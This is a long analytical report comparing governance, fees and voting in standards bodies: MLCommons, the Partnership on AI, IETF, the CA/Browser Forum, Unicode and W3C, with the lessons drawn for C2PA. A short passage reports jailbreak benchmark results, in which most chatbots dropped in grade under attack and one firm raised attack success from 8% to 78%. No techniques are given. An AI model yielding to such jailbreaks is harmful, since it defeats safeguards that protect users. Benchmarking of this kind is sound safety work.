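These results count somewhat against the theory that incumbents control everything. A group co-chaired by a Google employee published a lower grade for Google's flagship model than for Anthropic's. However, no model from the four main developers got less than "Good". The only "Poor" went to a model that MLCommons had chosen because its makers had done less to make it safe, so that grade is weak evidence of bias.

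MLCommons was less open about a harder test. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* tested 39 systems against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Under attack, 35 systems dropped in grade, six of them by two levels, and none of the 39 scored better than "Good". MLCommons removed the systems' names from the results, so a hospital choosing a chatbot could not use the results to avoid the weakest one.

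MLCommons says that it withholds names while a benchmark is in development, and that this draft focused on models with open weights. Withholding names is reasonable when a test may still contain mistakes, but it also spared the developers embarrassment when the results were at their worst.

The jailbreak results also show how lenient a relative grade can be. The cutoff between "Good" and "Fair" was 23.1%, so a system could give unacceptable answers to more than a fifth of the prompts and still be graded "Good". The true share may be lower. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so they often mark safe answers as harmful.

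Developers can also test in private before the official test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses the official judges and about half of the full prompt set. A company may use the results internally but may not publish them under the MLCommons name. This helps developers fix problems early, but the public might then see only the final, improved score.

### What critics found

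The most detailed assessment of AILuminate is favourable but not independent. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 benchmarks for the risk that users would draw wrong conclusions from them. It identified 57 ways a benchmark could mislead, such as developers training on the test questions, and gave benchmarks credit for each measure that made one of these problems less likely or less serious.

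AILuminate came first with an average of 74 out of 100, 13 points ahead of the runner-up. Its lowest score was 51, for comprehensiveness. But six of the paper's eleven authors also worked on AILuminate, and the AILuminate paper includes an early version of the same questionnaire. McGregor and colleagues do mark the benchmarks that share authors with their paper. The scoring also relies on what benchmark makers report about their own practices and does not require evidence.

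*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reviews about 110 studies critical of AI benchmarks in general. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the European Commission's research centre, so they are independent of MLCommons. The recurring problems they found included misaligned incentives, developers gaming the results, and commercial competition taking priority over wider social concerns. They also criticised one-off tests of text models. AILuminate 1.0 fits that description, since each of its conversations consists of one question and one answer.

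Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their test omits bias, reflects American cultural norms and does not imitate expert attackers, who would get harmful answers far more often. In a related study, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that MLCommons held no public comment period. An open working group did not make up for that, because people had to know about it and have time to attend.

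### From a grade to a label

Developers can still sell a chatbot that gets a poor grade from MLCommons, but the consortium is trying to make its grades matter more to buyers. In February it announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm (MLCommons, 2026). It plans a simple risk label for non-specialist buyers, and a paid or free testing service for developers would feed into it.

 

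Developers could use that service to practise and to get official results before releasing a model. MLCommons presents the programme as a way to supply the measurements that ISO's AI management standard lacks. If large buyers start to demand the label, a "Fair" rating could reduce a developer's sales, and the companies in the working group would have a stronger reason to resist a harder test.

A company that advertises a grade from MLCommons must sell the same system that was tested, including its safety features, and must not tune the system merely to raise its score. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a company that breaks these rules can lose the right to use the trademarks, face a public correction or be permanently banned from the benchmark. The rules protect the integrity of the grade, but they do not require anyone to take the test or reach a particular level of safety.

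### Equal seats in the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require its board to have as many directors from non-profits as from companies. The organization says its board started with six non-profit directors and six company seats, which went to its early corporate funders. About five years later, it changed the bylaws so that company seats were no longer limited to the founders. *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* describes a plan to expand the board to 18 directors over three years.

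With nine directors on each side, neither could win a simple majority without at least one vote from the other. This gives the non-profits a much stronger position than public-interest groups have in C2PA, where they hold no Steering Committee seats. The board must also approve every new partner, so the non-profit directors could stop companies from filling the Partnership with their allies if they voted together, and the company directors could block a critic in the same way.

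The directors have less control over what the Partnership publishes. They approve its overall research and strategy but do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. This rule is meant to stop companies from suppressing recommendations that threaten their profits, but it also prevents the non-profit directors from insisting on stricter ones. The staff and the partners who work with them therefore have most of the influence over the text.

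Outsiders often cannot tell which partners contributed to a policy paper. VentureBeat reported in its coverage of Access Now's departure that the Partnership publishes its member list but rarely discloses these contributors. An equal board does not help much with this, since a company could shape a draft long before any director saw it.

The Partnership on AI reports that companies supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropic funders 47%. Each company partner makes an annual contribution. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support, so a company cannot pay for a particular project and then claim a say in its findings. A company could still threaten to stop contributing, but philanthropic money makes that threat weaker than it would be in a body funded only by industry.

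### Why Access Now left

The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, after about a year as a member. When it joined, it had said that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards. In its resignation letter, it wrote that it had learned from its peers but had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". VentureBeat's headline attributed the resignation to a lack of change among technology companies.

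Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that the organisation worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour and that she hoped this work would produce results. Her reply did not really address the complaint, because a member charity cannot easily see or join private work with companies.

Non-profits held half of the board seats throughout Access Now's membership, so its resignation suggests that equal board representation does not guarantee much influence over the daily work, or over what companies do afterwards. But the resignation reflected one organisation's judgement, made before the Partnership revised its bylaws. The ACLU, Article 19 and WITNESS were all still partners in 2025, and presumably thought membership was worth their time.

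The Partnership has taken some clear positions. For example, it opposed using algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. That position probably did its founding companies little harm, so it is weak evidence that the Partnership would confront them over their main products.

### Guidance without penalties

The Partnership's framework on synthetic media is a better test because it concerns products that several partners sell. It mainly recommends that organisations that build, create or distribute AI-generated media get consent from the people depicted and disclose that the media is synthetic.

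Eighteen supporters submitted case studies on how they had dealt with such questions. The last round came from Google and two civil society organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa. The Partnership drew practical lessons about trust and dignity from the case studies, which also give other organisations the real examples that abstract principles lack. But supporters wrote about their own work, so the collection cannot show how often they follow the framework or what happened in cases they left out.

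The Partnership's framework is voluntary, and a supporter that ignored it would risk little more than embarrassment. If a platform stops labelling synthetic video, the Partnership can criticise it but cannot make it start again. MLCommons, by contrast, can ban a company that misuses a grade, and C2PA can refuse a product that fails its conformance checks.

### Would equal seats work in C2PA?

Companies hold most of the votes in MLCommons, whose grades could affect their sales, and half of the votes in the Partnership, whose guidance they can disregard. Two organisations are too few to establish that companies share power only where they have little to lose. The Partnership also had a different purpose from the start, since its founders wanted a forum for discussion and not a technical standard.

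Reformers might still want to copy the Partnership's board. If C2PA added eleven non-profits to its eleven Steering Members and kept its 75% rule, a specification would need 17 of 22 votes, and six members could block it. Six of the current members make AI generators, so they could still block a rule they all disliked. The non-profits could block a harmful proposal on their own, which they cannot do now, but they would need the votes of at least six current members to pass a protective one.

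Equal seats would therefore give public-interest groups a strong ability to block proposals they oppose, but only a modest ability to demand more. For these groups to gain more influence, C2PA would also have to lower its voting threshold, and companies might then leave or ignore its decisions.

Newer consortia have not generally moved towards equal seats. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project for open-source AI agent software, sells eight Platinum memberships at $350,000 each, ten times the price of a C2PA Steering seat. Each guarantees a place on the governing board, and all eight are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 for the right to nominate candidates for a shared seat. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free, but without a vote or a place on the board.

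## What fees, seats and votes did in other standards committees

C2PA keeps its votes private, so the best evidence on whether money and seats change a committee's decisions comes from older bodies in other fields. Some left much better records because they worked in public or were sued.

### Commercial stakes and delay

The IETF, which writes internet protocols, has no formal membership, so a company cannot buy a vote there. The economist Timothy Simcoe asked in *Standard Setting Committees* (2010) whether commercial interests still affected the IETF's work.

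Simcoe starts with a model of a committee in which each member backs its own proposal and everyone must agree before one becomes the standard. Proposals improve over time, so some delay is useful. Whether the committee waits too long depends on *ω*, the private benefit of having one's own proposal win, and *γ*, the value a rival gets from each unit the winner gives up in concessions. If *γ* is 0.6, a winner that gives up 100 units provides its rival with only 60. When *ω* is zero or *γ* is one, the committee agrees at the best time for its members as a group. Otherwise the losers hold out too long, and they generally hold out longer when *ω* is higher or *γ* is lower.

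To test this, Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe measured commercial stakes by the share of organisations on each group's mailing list with .com or .net addresses, and called this the "suit-to-beard ratio".

The IETF publishes some documents as standards and others as information or experiments. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same group, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. So if commercial participation delays only the standards, the cause is more likely to be conflict than a slow chair or difficult technology.

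The average standard took 774 days and the average non-standard took 595. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to a non-standard. The commercial share grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly eight extra months for a typical standard. The 7.8-day estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group. It rose to 12.3 days when he corrected for the possibility that authors moved controversial drafts off the standards track.

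Standards with an author from a university or non-profit took about five months longer still. Simcoe suggests that these authors find it harder to make a deal. A large company can drop an objection in return for a patent licence or support in another committee, but a researcher who works on only one standard has little to trade. This result is less certain, because the delay shrank to three months and lost statistical significance in the within-group comparison. If the result is right, WITNESS probably also finds it harder to make deals in C2PA.

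Delay alone does not show that companies got their way. In earlier versions of the study, Simcoe found that other documents cited the slower standards more often, so the extra time may have gone into better or more important work. But when a proposed rule would cost incumbents money, they save that money for as long as the committee argues. The companies in the IETF mostly wanted a standard and disagreed about whose technology it should use, whereas a platform that dislikes a duty to display Content Credentials may be happy with no agreement.

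Simcoe cites Leiponen's 2008 study of wireless telecommunications, which found that a company's position in a network of alliances was correlated with the success of its proposals in a standards body. Well-connected companies may also write better proposals, so the correlation doesn't prove that their connections helped.

### How steel companies packed a meeting

Mark Nottingham, who writes about internet standards, explains that many standards bodies prefer consensus because voting invites "gaming and politics". A good example is the 1980 vote on electrical tubing described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988).

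The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the National Electrical Code, which sets rules for wiring buildings. Many state and local governments adopt the Code as law with little change, and many inspectors and insurers refuse products that it does not allow. The Code already allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, and the manufacturer Indian Head wanted it to allow plastic conduit too. The association's expert panel first rejected the proposal, then accepted it in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations, according to the appeals court's opinion, *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (OpenJurist). The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

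Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied recruited 155 of them, including employees from two divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel interests paid over $100,000 in fees and expenses, or more than $430 per recruit. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the recruits, none of whom spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted as instructed, only 164 other members opposed it.

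Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which rejected the appeal because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without violating them. Indian Head then sued. The jury agreed that Allied had broken no rule of the association. It also accepted that Allied acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, since there was some scientific concern about toxic fumes in high-rise fires. But it found that Allied had "subverted" the process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it awarded $3.8 million, to be tripled under antitrust law.

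The Supreme Court rejected, by seven votes to two, Allied's argument that influencing a code that governments adopt is a form of lobbying and therefore immune from antitrust liability. It held that following an association's rules is no defence in itself if those rules fail to stop members with a financial interest from biasing the process. Allied could present accurate scientific evidence to the association and lobby governments directly, but it risked liability if it packed the association with voters who shared its economic interest. The court decided only the question of immunity and did not say exactly when such conduct is illegal.

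The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 Code and for all buildings in 1987. So by spending $100,000, the steel companies kept a rival product out of the Code for three to six years.

Packing a C2PA working group would be harder. If a group had 26 active voting members, nine new General Members could together block any draft, for a total of $45,000 a year plus Linux Foundation membership. But the nine would have to be under separate control, and the Steering Committee would have to admit them. Its power to refuse members would help to keep out hired voters, though it could also keep out a charity.

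### A letter from the boiler committee

The other case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, involved two volunteers, and there was no vote until after the damage was done. FindLaw reproduces the Supreme Court's 1982 opinion.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a boiler code that 46 states adopted. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades, but in early 1971 it lost an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, to Hydrolevel, whose device included a time delay.

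John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller vice-president sent the letter, and ASME's staff passed it to Hardin as a matter of routine.

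Hardin could reply without consulting the subcommittee by treating the answer as "unofficial". The reply condemned time delays and went out on ASME stationery, signed by a staff member. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. When Hydrolevel complained the following year, the subcommittee, which James now chaired, voted to confirm the letter's intended meaning.

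James's role became public only in 1975, through testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. McDonnell & Miller and the insurance company settled for a combined $800,000. The trial court ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million, but an appeals court sent the amount back for recalculation.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers did with its apparent authority, whether or not ASME approved or benefited. Customers had believed the letter because of ASME's reputation. The Court reasoned that if a standards body could escape liability by not knowing what its officials were doing, it would have a motive to supervise them as little as possible. Three dissenting justices thought the ruling could ruin non-profit organisations. They pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries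 a year about the boiler code alone, and suggested that it might stop answering them. But ASME had already begun to publish its written interpretations, and it corrected a few after review.

The nearest equivalent in C2PA would be a biased decision that a rival's product does not comply with the standard. There is no sign that this has happened, but a Google employee has co-chaired the conformance task force, and Google's competitors need approval from the task force's programme. Publishing the reasons for refusals would be an easy safeguard of the kind ASME adopted.

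### What antitrust law asks of a consortium

Under *Allied Tube*, companies that use their votes on a standard to shut out a competitor may have to pay damages, even if they follow the standards body's procedures. The body itself may also have to pay damages for what its officials do in its name, under *Hydrolevel*. Neither ruling requires a consortium to write strict standards or give charities a seat.

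According to a footnote in *Allied Tube*, Allied's lawyer conceded that the company would have had no immunity if the association had given steel producers a veto over changes to the Code. C2PA's situation is close to this, since any three Steering Members have such a veto. Even if C2PA's members had no immunity, a plaintiff would still have to show harm to competition. A start-up might have a case if C2PA's largest members voted together to exclude its watermark. A person deceived by a fake picture because C2PA had chosen a weak rule almost certainly would not have one. Antitrust law is therefore more useful for stopping incumbents from excluding rivals than for stopping them from avoiding costs.

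Consortia can also limit the antitrust damages they might have to pay. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a joint venture can tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission who its members are. In specified circumstances, anyone who later brings an antitrust suit against it can recover only actual damages. MLCommons filed its latest update in January 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026). Simcoe notes that a 2004 law gave registered standards bodies similar protection from triple damages.

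A limit of this kind would have reduced the award in *Allied Tube* from $11.4 million to $3.8 million. It reduces what a losing defendant pays but does not prevent lawsuits. The notices also help outsiders a little, because they put changes in membership on the public record.

### Certificates, and the company that stopped waiting for a vote

The CA/Browser Forum writes rules for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Like browsers, C2PA validators need to determine which certificate issuers to trust. The Forum publishes how each member voted, and its long dispute over how long certificates should last shows what votes can and cannot do.

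The Forum has two classes of voting member. Certificate issuers, such as DigiCert, supply certificates to websites. "Certificate consumers", mostly browser makers, decide which issuers their software will trust. A ballot needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by consumers, not counting abstentions. The 30 issuers that voted in 2025 and the four consumers therefore needed each other's support to pass a rule.

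A website's certificate can remain valid after the site changes hands or someone steals its key. An issuer can revoke the certificate, but CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes the systems for checking revocation as slow and unreliable. A shorter lifetime limits the harm even if nobody checks for revocation, but websites then have to replace their certificates more often. Robin Alden (2017) voted no on *Ballot 185 (Revised)* on behalf of the issuer Comodo, writing that many certificate holders lacked the expertise, staff or automation to cope.

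The table gives the yes, no and abstain counts for four of the votes. The earlier results come from the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017), *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) and *Ballot SC031* (2020).

| Date | Proposal | Issuers | Consumers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Maximum of about one year | 1–24–3 | 2 yes, 2 no | Failed |
| September 2019 | Maximum of about one year | 11–20–2 | 7–0–0 | Failed |
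| July 2020 | Add browser makers' own requirements to the common rules | 15–4–1 | 5–0–1 | Passed |
| April 2025 | Maximum of 47 days by March 2029 | 25–0–5 | 4–0–0 | Passed |

After the first defeat, members compromised in March 2017 on *Ballot 193* (CA/Browser Forum, 2017), which cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 39 months to 825 days. In 2019 every consumer that voted supported shortening it further, but only 35% of the issuers that took a side agreed, so the issuers vetoed the change.

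Five months later, at a meeting in Bratislava in February 2020, Apple's representative cited the two failed ballots and said that Apple would itself enforce a 398-day limit for certificates issued from 1 September (CA/Browser Forum, *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava*, 2020). Google's representative voiced support. Apple didn't need a vote because it decides which certificates iPhones and the Safari browser accept.

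Apple would reject certificates that exceeded the limit. It would also treat them as a policy violation, for which it could stop trusting the issuer altogether, as Dean Coclin (2020) explained in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*. The security researcher Scott Helme, in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, put Safari's market share at around 18% and thought that was plenty for Apple to enforce the change alone. Few websites would accept showing an error to almost a fifth of their visitors.

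Chrome and Mozilla followed Apple, and the Forum then adopted the same one-year limit by ballot, according to *Root Causes 486*, a podcast by Sectigo, the issuer formerly called Comodo. Seven of the issuers that had voted no in 2019 voted yes in July 2020, when a no vote could hardly have saved the longer certificates.

In 2025, Apple proposed a much stricter limit of 47 days for certificates, and no issuer voted against it. Of the 20 issuers that had opposed one-year certificates in 2019, seven voted yes (one of them under a new name), three abstained and ten do not appear among the voters. The new rule is already partly in force. SSL.com, an issuer, has used a 198-day limit since March 2026, according to its page *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

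Apple's power probably does not fully explain this reversal. Comodo voted no in 2017 but yes in 2019 under its new name, before Apple acted, and it endorsed the 2025 ballot. Better automation may have persuaded some issuers, and the 2025 proposal gave issuers four years to adjust. Still, Apple had already acted alone, so issuers knew it could do so again, and they may have preferred a negotiated timetable to another announcement.

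### How far the lesson carries to C2PA

Apple's limit suggests that control of a widely used product can matter more than votes, even in a body whose rules protect each side from the other. In C2PA, platform owners such as Google, Meta and TikTok have such control. If the Steering Committee blocked a strict rule, one of these companies could still apply it to its own service, and perhaps to the tools and advertisers that depend on that service. The company could just as easily ignore a strict rule that the committee passed.

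A platform would have less leverage than Apple, though. Browsers can refuse a website with a bad certificate because most websites have good ones. Most pictures have no Content Credentials, so a platform that refused every picture without them would lose most of what its users post. It would have to start with something narrower, such as AI-generated advertisements, where it has a contract with the picture's supplier.

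The two cases also differ in who has to do the work. Apple's limit made work for issuers and websites, while Apple could present it as protection for its own users. A duty to preserve and display Content Credentials would make work for the platforms themselves. A platform might use its power to make camera companies or AI developers attach better records, but it has much less reason to take on demanding work itself.

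Even when a dominant company protects the public, the people burdened by its decision may have no say in it. Alden's customers without technical staff had no vote in the Forum, and Apple did not need their agreement. Small newsrooms could be in the same position if a large platform accepted only certificates they could not afford. C2PA's appeals procedure would not help them, because the platform would be applying its own policy.

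The Forum's separate votes may be more useful to reformers than Apple's example. C2PA could require separate majorities from the companies that create records and the companies that display them, and could add a third group for public-interest members. A small group would then keep its influence however many companies joined. But each group would also gain a veto, and a single organisation could control that veto if its group had few active members. CA/Browser Forum's *Results of Ballot CSC-31* (2025) shows that Microsoft cast the only consumer vote when the Forum voted in November 2025 to shorten the life of certificates for software.

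## Unicode and W3C: votes for paying members

The Unicode Consortium and W3C both let organisations buy a vote, as C2PA does, and Adobe, Google and Microsoft have taken part in all three. Unicode and W3C publish much more about their decisions than C2PA does, so it is easier to see what large companies get from their votes and what they get in other ways.

### What a Unicode vote costs

The Unicode standard gives every letter, symbol and emoji a number, so that text typed on one device appears correctly on another. The Unicode Consortium's *Membership Levels* gives these prices:

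| Level | Annual fee | Vote in technical committees | Vote for the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $50,000 | One | Yes |
| Supporting | $20,000 | Half | No |
| Associate | $5,000 | None | No |
| Individual | $75 | None | No |
| Student | $35 | None | No |

Two half-votes cost $40,000, so Supporting Members pay less per vote. But they have no say in who sits on the board, which appoints the chairs of the technical committees. Non-profits can ask for a discount.

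Few members of the Unicode Consortium regularly use the votes they pay for on the Unicode Technical Committee (UTC), which decides what goes into the standard. The consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026) list eight Full and four Supporting Members in July 2026, with ten votes between them. Only Adobe, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley had attended at least three of the last five meetings, the threshold for regular attendance. Together they had 4.5 votes. The *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 181* (2024) list the same five regular attenders. India's IT ministry and the state of Tamil Nadu each had half a vote in July 2026 but did not attend regularly.

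The four companies hold their position largely because they attend meetings regularly. Airbnb and Salesforce are also Full Members and could vote at the next meeting. But a company whose phones have to display every new character has a strong reason to send someone each time, unlike a government that cares about one or two scripts.

### How the committee decides

Under the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® Technical Group Procedures* (2024), the chair asks whether any voting member opposes a proposal or wants a vote on it. If none does, the proposal passes by consensus. Otherwise a member can move for a vote, which someone from another organisation must second. The proposal passes if the yes votes outweigh the no votes, and abstentions do not count.

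If only the five regulars vote, any three of the companies can therefore pass a proposal. If the companies split two against two, Berkeley's half-vote breaks the tie. A minority can block a text in C2PA, but in Unicode it can usually only delay one, by asking the chair to postpone a new proposal to the next meeting.

The committee can bind later votes by declaring a decision a "precedent", which takes at least twice as many votes for the declaration as against it. Overturning the precedent takes the same margin. A stability policy is stronger still, because only the chief executive, the chief technology officer and the committee chairs can adopt or change one, and they must be unanimous.

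Under the best-known of these policies, Unicode never removes, renumbers or renames a character after publishing it, so one punctuation mark has had the misspelt word "BRAKCET" in its official name since 2005. The policies protect people who have no vote, such as a librarian whose files contain a rare letter, because no later majority can give that letter's number to something else. They also save the vendors from rewriting their software, so they are little evidence that Unicode will burden its largest members.

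Outsiders can follow much of this. The committee publishes its minutes and many of the proposals it considers, and after a formal vote it must record the number and weight of the votes on each side. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions*, formal votes are rare because most decisions pass without dissent. But the minutes need not describe the debate, the chair can agree to send non-voters out of the room, and the committee does not have to answer an outsider's proposal. Publication can also be slow. In July 2026, a committee officer apologised for the delay in posting the approved minutes of five earlier meetings.

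### A rifle and an Indian script

In 2016 the committee was about to add a rifle emoji as part of a set for Olympic sports. BuzzFeed News reported in June that Apple had told the committee it would not support a rifle on its devices and had asked that it not become an emoji. Microsoft also spoke against it. The committee kept the rifle as an ordinary black-and-white symbol but did not classify it as an emoji, so phone makers had no reason to put it on their emoji keyboards.

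Apple had one vote, like any other Full Member. Its influence came from the iPhone, since an emoji that iPhone users cannot see is of little use to anyone else. In a related change that summer, Apple redrew its pistol emoji as a water pistol. It did not need the committee's approval because Unicode defines what a character is and lets vendors decide how to draw it. By the end of 2018, the other large vendors had also switched to toy guns.

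Large vendors clearly got their way on the rifle emoji, but it is a poor example of capture. Drawing one more picture would have cost Apple almost nothing, and many people with no stake in the company would have agreed with it about guns.

In July 2026, the Unicode committee made a decision that inconvenienced the vendors' own engineers. It had approved 40 characters for Chisoi, a script from eastern India, for version 18 of the standard. Unicode keeps its character set identical to that of a formal standard, ISO/IEC 10646, so when the ISO working group responsible for that standard decided to remove Chisoi, the Unicode committee postponed the script to version 19. It also renamed 11,328 ancient Chinese characters at the ISO group's request. Ken Whistler, who has to update many of the documents, called such late removals highly disruptive because the data files were already prepared. Unicode's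 stability policies would have prohibited both changes after version 18 was released.

Here, ISO's national members constrained a consortium of companies. The Unicode Consortium has described the usual practice as "bicameral", meaning that both sides must agree before a character is added. China and India have nevertheless questioned how much weight the consortium would have under a proposed new arrangement. But the vendors lost a few weeks' work at most, and no company had a commercial reason to insist on Chisoi in 2026. At the same meeting, the committee also set aside numbers for 54 signs used by the philosopher Leibniz. Large companies seem quite willing to support work with little commercial value when it requires little of them.

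### One member, one vote at W3C

W3C sets its fees by an organisation's revenue, type and country. The figures below are for members that pay in US dollars and come from a fee table that W3C introduced in July 2024. The sample prices in W3C's *Membership Fees* were the same in April 2026.

| Organisation | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| Company with revenue of at least $1 billion | $77,000 |
| Company with revenue of $500 million to $1 billion | $68,500 |
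| Company with revenue of $50 million to $500 million | $25,000 |
| Smaller company, non-profit or public agency in a high-income country | $7,900 |
| Non-profit or public agency in an upper-middle-income country | $3,810 |
| Non-profit or public agency in a lower-middle-income country | $1,905 |
| Non-profit or public agency in a low-income country | $953 |

A very small organisation that has not been a member in the past two years can join for $2,250 in richer countries.

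W3C's *Process Document* (2023) gives each member one representative on the Advisory Committee, which oversees W3C's work. An American charity therefore pays about a tenth of what Google pays and gets the same vote. Members elect two smaller bodies, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group, and vote on appeals. When they review a finished specification, however, they send comments and objections, and W3C (2025) says these reviews are "technically not votes".

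W3C's working groups write the specifications, mostly in public, and have to address the issues people raise. Anyone who still disagrees with a decision can file a formal objection, even if they don't represent a member. The staff then have up to 90 days to look for a compromise. The objection becomes public if it concerns a public document, though the staff can leave out the objector's name when the matter is minor.

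Until 2023 W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, made the final ruling on most objections. Without a Director, according to a W3C review of early experiments, the organisation needed a way to handle objections that members would trust to be thorough and unbiased. The W3C Council, drawn from the two elected bodies and the staff, now does this. It tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. Its members are not supposed to represent their employers. According to W3C's *Minutes* (2025), the ballot is secret, but the Council's report names those who voted and gives the totals.

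The objector has to make the case. W3C advises that "this is bad for privacy" is not enough of an argument, and that the Council should not be expected to do the objector's research. This probably favours organisations that can afford experts, although W3C also tells the Council in the same guidance to consider views that are under-represented where the original decision was made.

The Council has upheld objections in only one of the ten formal cases that W3C lists. That case concerned a plan to retire an old standard for making phones vibrate, so it is weak evidence of whether the Council would oppose a large company on something important. The more informative disputes all began under the Director.

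### Encrypted Media Extensions

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) lets a web page play encrypted video, such as a Netflix film, by connecting the browser to separate software that decrypts it. That software is a form of digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts copying. EME standardises the connection but not the decryption software, which is usually proprietary.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group and W3C member, began objecting in 2013. One of its main concerns was section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which can make it illegal to bypass DRM even for a lawful purpose. Someone who found a security hole in the decryption software, or wrote a program to add warnings for viewers with epilepsy, could face a lawsuit.

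EFF offered to drop its opposition if W3C's members signed a covenant promising not to use such laws over EME unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. EFF reported that more than three-quarters of those who commented on the proposal supported it, including Stanford University and the payments company Ripple. Berners-Lee later described it as the request of "a minority of Members". Both statements can be true because many members did not comment.

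On 6 July 2017 Berners-Lee approved EME. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* answers seven groups of objections. He supported the idea of protecting researchers, but W3C had tried several times to agree on a covenant and failed. The members had chartered the work without any such condition, so he thought it would be wrong to let a minority add one at the end.

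EFF appealed six days later. According to Boing Boing's *EFF has appealed the W3C's decision to make DRM for the web* (2017), 5% of members could force a vote, and a simple majority could overrule the Director. EFF asked W3C to poll the members on whether to negotiate a covenant first. W3C reported the result as a vote on the Director's decision itself, with 108 members in favour, 57 against and 20 abstaining. W3C (2017) published EME as a standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day.

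Large companies were mostly on the winning side. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Netflix had all worked on EME, and the film industry's trade association praised the result. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) argued that no real debate was possible once Netflix and the trade association, a fairly new W3C member, had insisted on DRM. The article also criticised the secrecy of the vote. Only the totals are public, not how each member voted, and W3C defends confidential discussion as a way to let members be frank.

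Equal votes did not help EFF, because most of the members that voted disagreed with it, or at least with its appeal. EFF would have won if 26 of the 108 members that voted against it had switched sides. Under C2PA's 75% rule, it would have won without any of them switching, because 108 votes are only 58% of the 185 cast.

Blocking the standard would not have removed EME from anyone's computer, because browsers had already built it in. In W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017), Berners-Lee argued that W3C "does not have any power to forbid anything" and that film companies would otherwise push viewers towards apps, which can spy on them more easily. The campaigner Zak Rogoff, quoted in a reader's comment below the post, replied that a refusal would still have weakened DRM in public opinion and warned the companies. This is a fair point about W3C's reputation, but it does not help much with the covenant.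 Berners-Lee also noted that the companies in the working group were not the ones most likely to sue, and a consortium cannot bind companies that never joined.

W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate*, by its chief executive, credits the critics with improvements to security, privacy and accessibility. The final standard bars the decryption software from making its own network connections and requires a way for users to clear the data it stores. It does not say how browsers should isolate the software from the rest of the computer. When a commenter on Berners-Lee's post complained about this, the working group's chair replied that a request to specify it had been outside the group's charter. Most of the changes after the last review made existing rules easier to find. The Director admitted that the standard could not "technically enforce a complete protection for users".

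The dispute also shows a limit of giving each organisation one vote. EFF claimed that many members' representatives had privately called EME a terrible idea. Nobody can check this, but representatives vote for their employers, so even a widely shared professional opinion might not have changed the count. *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation* (Pitts, 2017) sets out the position of one of the members that objected openly, the Ethereum Foundation, some of whose researchers do security work.

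### Do Not Track

Large companies wanted what EME gave them, but they would have had to give something up to comply with Do Not Track. Do Not Track was a signal that a browser could send to tell a website that the user did not want to be tracked. W3C set up a working group in September 2011 to define the signal and how websites should respond to it.

The signal was easy to send, and the main browsers soon offered it, but privacy advocates and the advertising industry disagreed about what compliance should require. Privacy advocates wanted websites and advertising networks to stop collecting most data about people who sent the signal, while the industry wanted to keep more of its existing practices. They also disagreed about what "tracking" meant.

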